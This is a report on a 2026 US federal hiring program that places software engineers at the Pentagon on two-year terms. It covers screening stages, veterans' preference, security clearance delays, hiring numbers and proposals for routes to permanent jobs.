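She could apply to War Force, since the job was open to current federal employees, but she would be giving up a permanent job for a two-year one.

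Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered awards of up to $25,000 each for the top 15% of the Pentagon's existing civilian staff, according to GovCIO's *War Department Expands Pay Tools to Keep High‑Skill Civilians*. A $25,000 award would close most of the database administrator's pay gap for a year.

### Two years, or at most four

The appointment lasts two years, and the hiring agency can extend it to a maximum of four. According to USAJOBS, the extension depends on the agency's needs. When the appointment ends, an engineer who wants another federal job has to compete for it.

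An engineer also has to complete a trial period, during which the agency can dismiss her more easily. The government's basic pension normally requires five years of civilian service, so an engineer who stayed all four years wouldn't qualify unless she had worked for the government before or came back later.

These terms are much more attractive to someone who already plans to move on to a company than to a 45-year-old with a mortgage, who may be the better engineer.

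### From résumé to job offer

Applicants went through OPM's tests first and only then met the offices that might hire them. The steps below come from USAJOBS.

| Stage | What it screens for | How a candidate can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé and questionnaire | Whether applicants report that they meet the minimum requirements | Leaving out a document, or answering that they lack a requirement |
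| General assessment, about two hours | Skills such as reasoning, reading, attention to detail and teamwork | Scoring below the pass mark, or missing the deadline 48 hours after applications close |
| Coding test, 90 minutes | Programming, turning a requirement into working code, and finding bugs | Scoring below the pass mark, or running out of time |
| Résumé review | Evidence of the required experience | Describing real experience too vaguely |
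| OPM interview | The same minimum requirements, in conversation | Failing to show them |
| Agency interview and reference check | Suitability for a particular post | No office choosing them while the list is valid |
| Background investigation | Trustworthiness, and eligibility for a clearance if the post needs one | A problem in the record, or taking another job during the wait |

Giving the two tests before anyone reads the résumés closely saves work for OPM, whose staff had shrunk by a third, because the tests reduce the number of applicants to review. But applicants could spend three and a half hours on tests and then learn that their experience didn't qualify.

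OPM wanted three kinds of experience, paid or unpaid: working with users or other groups to understand what they need, putting technology to use inside an organization, and software engineering. The first is especially important for a forward-deployed engineer, but a coding test doesn't measure it. The general assessment covers it a little, under headings such as customer service and teamwork, and the only other place to assess it is in the two interviews.

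Résumés were limited to two pages and had to list every significant job, with the month and year of each and the hours worked per week. This was harder for someone with a 20-year career than for a recent graduate. OPM also didn't look at cover letters, portfolios or links, so engineers couldn't direct it to their public code, which is often the best evidence of their ability.

Candidates could pause the general assessment but not the coding test. OPM normally reuses a person's answers to the general assessment for a year, so someone who had failed it for another federal job that spring could fail again without a chance to retake it.

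OPM expected to hold its interviews in July and August, and promised to email applicants after each step.

#### Offers from other agencies

Other agencies could hire from the same list, so an applicant who wanted to work for the military could lose the chance in the last stages of selection. Suppose the Department of Housing and Urban Development makes an engineer a tentative offer on Monday, and a Pentagon office has asked to interview her on Thursday. OPM may remove her from consideration elsewhere if she accepts, which could rule out the Pentagon interview, or from the list altogether if she declines.

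OPM wrote "may" in both cases, so the outcome is uncertain, but a cautious person would probably take the first offer. The Pentagon could therefore lose engineers that its own campaign had attracted, especially in offices that are slow to make offers.

After a tentative offer, the agency makes a final offer only if the candidate passes a background check, which covers things like past addresses, employment, finances, criminal record and drug use, according to Go Government's *Background Checks and Security Clearances for Federal Jobs*. It makes sense for candidates to keep their current jobs until they have the final offer.

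### How veterans' preference works in practice

Veterans who passed OPM's tests went ahead of everyone else on the list. The effect of this preference depends on how many veterans pass and how many accept an offer.

In a hypothetical example, a list has 100 qualified candidates, 30 of them veterans, and one office has 20 posts to fill. If the office ignored veteran status and found everyone equally suitable, it would hire six veterans and 14 non-veterans on average. Now suppose it must make offers to all the veterans before considering anyone else.

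| Veterans who decline or drop out | Veterans hired | Others hired |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |

The office can't hire any of the other 70 until 11 of the 30 veterans drop out. Those 70 passed the same tests, and some may have scored higher.

A non-veteran's chances may also depend on which office hires from the shared list first. If another office had already hired 20 of the veterans, only ten would be left, and this office could give at least half its posts to other people.

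The rule is probably less of a disadvantage for the Pentagon than for a civilian agency. A veteran may already know how a motor pool or a headquarters works, which a forward-deployed engineer would otherwise have to learn. Some veterans also have a current security clearance, and a new one takes months. Within the department, accepting the earlier vetting of someone who moves to a new organization takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

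#### The Waterman dispute

On 9 July, while War Force was still accepting applications, Pete Waterman criticized how agencies were using the rule. Waterman directs FedRAMP, the GSA program that sets security standards for cloud services used by the government. In a LinkedIn post that he later deleted, he called veterans' preference "brutally unfair when taken to the extreme of blocking any consideration of non-veterans". He wrote that even Tech Force had stopped his team from looking at other candidates until it had made offers to all the veterans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting*.

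He also apologized to civilians who had applied to a new FedRAMP cybersecurity team. He wrote that GSA's personnel office had promised him the best-qualified candidates and then reviewed only veterans. He thought FedRAMP's future was "pretty dark" if it couldn't hire people who had worked on cloud services at companies, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans’ hiring preference comments*.

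Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* that GSA put Waterman on leave on 31 July. The agency's head, Edward Forst, said it had "zero tolerance for comments that disparage or disrespect America's veterans" and pointed out that veterans made up about 30% of its staff. Waterman returned to his job on 27 August, according to MeriTalk. GSA didn't publicly explain why it had reinstated him.

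Others besides Forst defended the rule. A chief executive who is a veteran replied to Waterman that many qualified veterans could do the work. A Treasury Department recruiter wrote that training personnel offices was a better solution than directing frustration at veterans or the laws protecting them. OPM justifies the preference as recognition of the income people give up while they serve.

The recruiter had a good answer to one of Waterman's complaints. If GSA's personnel office considered only veterans for the cybersecurity team, it may have misapplied the rule, and training could fix that. Training wouldn't change the Tech Force list, though, because it was designed to put veterans first. The chief executive was surely right that qualified veterans exist, but there may not have been enough of them on the list, or they may have lacked the cloud experience FedRAMP needed. Forst answered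 a criticism of veterans that Waterman hadn't quite made, although Waterman's term for non-veterans, "normal folks", was bound to offend.

Jenny Mattingley, a vice president at the Partnership for Public Service, told Nextgov/FCW that the rules had hardly changed since just after World War II and had often become "procedural hurdles". But Mattingley, who used to work on hiring reform at the White House budget office, said agencies have some freedom in applying them. In a program she helped lead, agencies tested everyone's skills first and applied the preference only among those who passed.

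Tech Force already worked that way, and Waterman was still unhappy. His case suggests that veterans' preference is hard to combine with a shared list of candidates. OPM's tests measure general programming ability because dozens of offices will use the results. An office that wants a specialist has to look for one among the veterans before it can consider anyone else. A Pentagon office that needed someone who knew satellite data could have the same problem.

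### How long a security clearance takes

A clearance doesn't automatically give an engineer access to classified material, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains. The candidate and agency submit the forms, investigators check her background, and an official decides whether she is trustworthy enough to get a clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, does most of the investigations.

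The latest official figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council oversees vetting across the government, and Kupor is one of its four leaders. The report groups cases by risk, so its Secret and Top Secret figures also include some jobs without access to classified information. The averages for contractors come from ClearanceJobs.

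| Average time | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole process, January to March 2026, fastest 90% of cases | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process, April to June 2026, projected | 82 days | 146 days |
| Whole process for contractors' staff, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| First decision allowing someone to start work, April to June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |

The official times had improved a lot. The Top Secret average for the last three months of 2025 was 205 days. But both government averages are still about twice the council's targets of 40 and 75 days.

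The council combines Pentagon civilians with contractors and a very large number of military recruits, so none of these figures describes the civilians alone. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) pointed out that this changes the averages. Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases also makes the process look faster, and the contractors' averages are longer partly because they include those cases. For contractors, the final decision takes longer on average than the investigation.

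There are other reasons for caution. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide on a job board for people with clearances, noted that the council's previous report had projected 85 and 148 days. The council then published exactly the same numbers as results, which is surprising. Jones also reported that GAO had checked 42 official statistics on clearance times from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate. Officials say they have since corrected the method.

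A War Force engineer will probably wait about three months for a Secret clearance or about five for a Top Secret one, though it could well take longer. The number of pending investigations rose in the spring of 2026, and the council warned that this could slow clearances. If investigators send back an incomplete application, fixing it takes another 12.5 days on average.

Jobs at the intelligence agencies, some of which belong to the Pentagon, usually take longer. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of nine to 12 months.

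Officials can speed up clearances. According to a book LawAI cites on the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, clearances took days instead of months once staff knew the head of their agency cared. Kupor said agencies had promised to handle Tech Force clearances as quickly as possible. But officials can't easily make exceptions for hundreds of engineers, especially for long.

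#### Starting before the final decision

An agency can let candidates start work before the final decision if it makes a preliminary determination after checking their forms, fingerprints and the most useful records. The full investigation continues in the meantime. About 80% of new workers start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council, though only around half of agencies had supplied data.

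An engineer who has permission to start work still needs an interim clearance to see classified information. Jones describes the rules for contractors' staff, which give a good idea of the limits. An interim clearance usually lasts no more than a year. It doesn't cover certain nuclear, NATO and communications-security material unless the person also has a final Secret clearance. The most closely guarded programs decide for themselves whom to admit. Officials can withdraw an interim clearance at any time, and the holder can't appeal.

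An engineer with an interim Secret clearance could probably work on something like the logistics report in the earlier example. Without one, she could still improve tools on GenAI.mil's unclassified network or prepare tests with harmless data.

#### How much of the term a delay could use up

An engineer's two years begin when she starts work, so waiting for a clearance doesn't shorten her service. If her office makes an offer on 31 August 2026 and waits for her final clearance, the official averages suggest she would start around 24 November with a Secret clearance or 26 January 2027 with a Top Secret one. The Pentagon would therefore wait up to five months for her.

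If she starts after a preliminary determination, the rest of the wait comes out of her term. Assuming that both processes begin on the same day:

Secret: 85 − 11 = 74 days, or 10% of two years

Top Secret: 148 − 24 = 124 days, or 17% of two years

If her case took as long as the average contractor's Top Secret clearance, she would wait 219 days, or 30% of her short appointment. Not all of that time would be wasted, because she could do unclassified work, get to know the people she will be helping and, if she has an interim clearance, handle some secret material.

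Starting early is usually better for the Pentagon, even though it uses up part of the term. The government doesn't pay an engineer while she waits, and a company can hire her in the meantime. Other agencies had the same problem. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

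## August to December 2026: hiring results and proposals to keep recruits longer

Pentagon offices were due to start choosing War Force engineers in August 2026. As of early December, neither OPM nor the Pentagon appears to have published how many people had applied, received offers or started work, or which units had received an engineer. So five months after the launch, outsiders can't compare the number hired with the goal of "hundreds" that a defense official gave Breaking Defense.

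Slow clearances could explain part of the silence. An engineer who accepted an offer at the end of August could still be waiting for a Top Secret clearance in December, so the Pentagon could have chosen hundreds of people even if few had started work.

Clearances don't explain why the number of applicants is missing, because OPM could have counted the applications as soon as they closed in July. In Tech Force's first round, the equivalent figure was public within two months of the deadline. Officials usually like to share a good number, so its absence is slightly discouraging, but it is weak evidence of failure.

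War Force's results can't be estimated from the government-wide Tech Force total, because the Pentagon could hire software engineers from the ordinary Tech Force lists and civilian agencies could hire from the War Force list. Even an exact count of Tech Force employees at the Pentagon would mix people hired from the War Force list with people hired from the ordinary ones.

### About 500 people at work across the government

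On 17 November, Kupor told FedTalks, a government technology conference, that Tech Force was "going really well" and had "just about 500 engineers" working at agencies. FedScoop pointed out that this was half the original goal of 1,000 for the first cohort and called the hiring "somewhat slow-going". An OPM spokesperson replied that the program was hiring on a rolling basis and said, "Agencies are hungry for this talent and we are going to hit our goal."

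Kupor and FedScoop can both be right, because the program started very slowly and then sped up. About 60 people were at work in June, so roughly 440 started over the next five months:

440 ÷ 5 = 88 a month

At that pace, Tech Force would reach 1,000 in about May 2027, more than a year after Kupor's first deadline. But most of the delay came before the summer, and 88 a month is 1,056 a year, slightly more than the yearly target.

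Agencies had selected only about 200 people by late May, so they must have selected at least 300 of the 500 later. The pace may not last, because the agencies that most wanted engineers probably hired first, and the first lists expire in the spring of 2027.

In May, Hennecken announced a target of 300 to 500 people by the end of summer, which Tech Force probably met. If people started at an even rate between June and November, about 340 would have been at work on 22 September. The target was much easier to meet than the 1,000 people Kupor had wanted by March.

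Agencies' own procedures continued to slow hiring. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said at a June panel that getting people started took a long time even when Tech Force supplied the candidates, according to FedScoop. Veterans' preference and security clearances also caused delays.

### Staffing plans and a target for early-career hiring

In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026). OPM also set a goal that early-career workers make up at least 33% of the government's outside hires.

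Executive Order 14356 requires agencies to submit the staffing plans every year and update them every quarter. President Trump aimed to direct new career appointments to the areas of greatest need, as GovCIO Media's *OPM Extends Tech Force Deadline as Program Tests New Federal Hiring Model* explains. Kupor hoped the plans would also help OPM send résumés to agencies with suitable openings.

A plan made before the financial year begins could be quite useful for Tech Force. An office that has already listed and funded its engineering posts can start interviewing when OPM sends it a list of candidates. Otherwise it has to settle those matters while the candidates wait, and some will take other jobs. But the federal financial year starts on 1 October, so guidance issued around the beginning of August left only two months to change the plans for 2027.

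The 33% goal could have less effect than it seems, because it applies to the share of new hires, not their number. A hypothetical agency might have 700 employees under 30, of whom 190 leave or turn 30 each year. For simplicity, all early-career hires in this example are under 30.

| People hired from outside | Early-career hires at 33% | Change in employees under 30 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 800 | 264 | +74 |
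| 400 | 132 | −58 |

The agency meets the goal in both cases, but it ends the year with fewer young employees in the second. After a year in which the Pentagon hired little more than a third of its usual number of civilians, the number of people hired matters at least as much as their ages.

### Whether young people want federal jobs

On 12 November, Kupor and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy spoke to students at Texas Christian University as part of a college recruiting tour. Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* that the tour came as young people's interest in federal work was declining and after the administration had cut the workforce.

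The cuts make the job harder to sell. Job security was traditionally one of the government's main attractions, and the events of 2025 weakened it. Kupor argues that young engineers don't much care about security, which is surely true of some of them. But that argument is less likely to persuade a new graduate considering a career in a field such as accounting or contracting, and the government needs those people too.

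The decline in interest is probably a bigger problem for the 33% goal than for War Force. Tech Force's first round drew nearly 10,000 applications for about 1,000 places, and the software jobs pay far more than most recent graduates could expect from the government. But applying is only a weak sign of interest, because a good engineer may apply to the Pentagon and several companies at once, then take the first attractive offer.

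*Federal agencies want young talent. They need to rethink the pitch* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that recruiting younger people has support in both parties, and quotes outside experts who argue that agencies should change how they present the work. War Force's pitch combined patriotism, frontier AI and a "tour of duty". If OPM published the number of applicants, that would give limited evidence of how well the pitch worked.

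In late October OPM promoted an online hiring fair for early-career candidates, which it called a "hire-palooza". Only people already in the federal hiring process could attend, and a good-government group complained that OPM had provided too little information about it (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM touts ‘hire-palooza’ event for early-career employees*). Such a fair can't attract new applicants, but it could help Tech Force-style hiring, where many qualified people wait on lists because no manager has spoken to them.

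A separate OPM proposal might discourage engineers who plan to return to industry. OPM wants all federal employees to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Wagner (2026), in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*. Pentagon engineers already have to protect classified information. If the agreement also limited what they could say about unclassified work, they would find it harder to show their next employer what they had done. In November, Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Greg Landsman introduced a bill to stop the administration from spending money on the plan.

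### Separate hiring tracks for more departments

At FedTalks, Kupor also said that OPM planned more recruiting efforts for individual departments, which he compared to NASA Force. FedScoop's account doesn't name the departments. Robles (2026) also reported the plan in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*.

A separate track is most useful when a department needs skills that the general tests don't measure, as NASA did. OPM promised to fit War Force to the Pentagon's "unique operational and mission requirements", but the campaign differed from general Tech Force recruiting mostly in its name and its appeal to patriotism. These may attract applicants who wouldn't have looked at a general Tech Force advertisement, but they don't help a Pentagon office find a specialist.

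Each new track also takes up OPM's time. If ten departments each ran their own campaign, OPM would have ten more sets of applicants to test, and a good engineer might have to apply several times. Departments with the most exciting names would probably attract more people than those that run housing programs. OPM could avoid some of this by testing everyone once and adding a short specialist test for each department.

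#### The Mission Engineer job

By December OPM was advertising a more specialized Pentagon job called "Mission Engineer". USAJOBS lists it as a Tech Force position in Washington, with many vacancies and a closing date of 22 December 2026. The length of service and pay match those of a War Force job there, but the work is very different.

Mission engineers simulate battles using the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling, software that lets analysts test how aircraft, missiles, satellites and radios perform together. An engineer might write a C++ add-on that represents a new missile, run the simulation with different radars and speeds, and estimate how often the missile survives to reach its target. She would then advise senior leaders on whether the missile deserves more research money. OPM wants mission engineers to have expertise in at least one field such as hypersonic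 flight, orbital mechanics or undersea warfare.

This job falls under general engineering and physical science, so it doesn't fit the description of War Force, which recruits software engineers. USAJOBS presents both jobs as part of Tech Force, however, so officials could still count them together in the future.

Canyon asked what the recruits would build. The War Force duties on USAJOBS don't mention weapons, but assessing weapons is central to the mission engineer's job in the advertisement. Tech Force therefore supplies people for weapons research as well as office software, although these engineers would test ideas on a computer rather than operate weapons in combat.

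Mission engineers also need a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which covers much of the government's intelligence. A recruit who accepted an offer on 1 March 2027 and waited the average time for a Top Secret clearance would start in late July, over seven months after applications closed.

### For and against two-year terms

The best argument for short terms is that they attract people who would never take a permanent government job. TechInformed, a technology news site, described the bet as a term long enough to build working systems but short enough to limit what senior engineers give up. Compare two years of GS-14 pay in Washington with the median advertised salary for a forward-deployed engineer at a company:

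2 × $188,000 − $292,624 = $83,376

An engineer who could earn that median gives up about $83,000 over two years, plus any company stock. If she stayed for four years and moved up a step each year, she would give up about $148,000, ignoring general raises at either employer. Some people will accept the two-year loss but not the four-year loss.

Short terms also bring in people who have recently used the newest tools. This matters at the Pentagon, where getting ChatGPT onto GenAI.mil took most of a year. An engineer who stays in government for a decade can keep up with the field, but it takes more work.

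Kupor treats the engineers' departure as part of the plan. He expects those who move to good jobs in industry to attract the next applicants. Nobody can test this until the first Tech Force terms end in 2028.

The drawback is that an engineer who leaves takes her knowledge of the software with her. In the logistics example, if the agent broke and none of the officers could read its code, they might have to go back to writing the report by hand.

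Starting and finishing also take up a larger share of a short term. An engineer might have only limited access for her first four months, while she waits for a Top Secret clearance, and spend her last three months writing instructions and training a successor.

Two years: 24 − 7 = 17 months

Four years: 48 − 7 = 41 months

The longer appointment gives the Pentagon almost two and a half times as much main working time for about twice the salary. The Pentagon can already extend a term to four years without a new law. But it would have to decide early, because an engineer who learns about the extension in her 23rd month has probably accepted another job.

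Hiring all of War Force's recruits in one round creates another problem. Six engineers who join the same team in December 2026 will all be due to leave in December 2028. If the team had hired three of them a year later, three people who knew the software would remain. President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so many of the officials who started War Force may leave at about the same time as its engineers. A new administration could easily decide not to replace the engineers.

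The two sides could agree on much of this. Young engineers could move on to industry, as Kupor wants, if each office also kept a permanent employee who understands the software. But the Pentagon would have to hire or train those employees, and it has just lost tens of thousands of permanent civilians.

#### Evidence from the Digital Corps

The US Digital Corps shows that some technologists on two-year terms want to stay. From the beginning, GSA offered fellows a chance at a permanent job if they completed the program. According to GSA (2024), 95% of graduates from the first cohort, which started in 2022, chose to remain in the federal government.

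The 95% figure is encouraging, but it represents at most 38 people, since the first cohort had 40 fellows. GSA published it in August 2024, soon after their fellowships ended and before the cuts of 2025. It shows that they wanted to stay at that point, but not how long they stayed.

The Digital Corps also attracted different people. Someone who accepts $86,000 for a job that can lead to a government career probably wants that career. Kupor recruited for Tech Force partly by promising a good start in industry, so a smaller share of its engineers would probably stay even if they had the same offer. If only a quarter of 300 War Force engineers stayed, the Pentagon would still keep 75 people who knew its systems, about twice as many as were in the whole first Digital Corps cohort.

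### A faster route to permanent jobs

Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from northern Virginia, has proposed the Keep Federal Tech Talent Act, which would give technologists in programs such as Tech Force a faster route to permanent federal jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). He wants to make longer service possible.

Walkinshaw had criticized Tech Force when it began. In *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*, he was glad that the administration now saw the need for skilled technologists but said it had spent the previous year "firing or forcing out thousands of them". He was particularly concerned about the loss of institutional knowledge, meaning what employees know about how their agency and its systems work. His bill responds to that concern by trying to keep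 the new employees long enough to gain such knowledge.

The bill was new in mid-November 2026, and it will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Walkinshaw would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Non-competitive eligibility could give technologists a faster route to permanent jobs in the competitive service. It lets an agency hire someone without holding an open competition, though the person must still be qualified and no agency has to hire them. Former Peace Corps volunteers already get this status for a limited time.

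Non-competitive eligibility could make a large difference to an individual engineer. Suppose a War Force recruit's term ends in December 2028, and her office has a permanent post for someone to maintain the software she wrote. Under the present rules, the office has to advertise the post, and hiring that way takes about 100 days. If she isn't a veteran and a qualified veteran applies, she could lose the post to that applicant. With non-competitive eligibility, her manager could appoint her without advertising it.

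Veterans' groups might object for that reason. A broader objection is that making these jobs permanent would bring people into the competitive service who never went through its normal process. Open competition is meant to stop managers from giving permanent jobs to people they like, and War Force's hiring authority lets agencies skip the usual ranking of candidates because the jobs are temporary.

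This objection seems fairly weak for War Force engineers. OPM advertised their job to the public, and they had to pass two tests and two rounds of interviews. Their managers would also have watched them work for two years, which is better evidence than another résumé. Congress could reduce the remaining risk by limiting the status to people with good performance reviews.

It is harder to know whether the right people would stay. The strongest engineers will have the best offers from companies and may leave whatever the rules are, so a faster route might mainly keep people with fewer alternatives. Even so, much of the maintenance work requires only a competent engineer who knows the system well.

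Even with a faster route to permanent posts, an agency would still need money for them, and under Executive Order 14356 it would probably have to fit a new career appointment into its staffing plan. LawAI suggested that Congress could give agencies specific funding to hire Tech Force fellows, which would help pay for the temporary jobs but not necessarily for permanent posts afterward.

Congress has some time to decide, because the first Tech Force term began in May 2026 and will end in May 2028 unless OPM extends it. Most War Force terms will end several months later.
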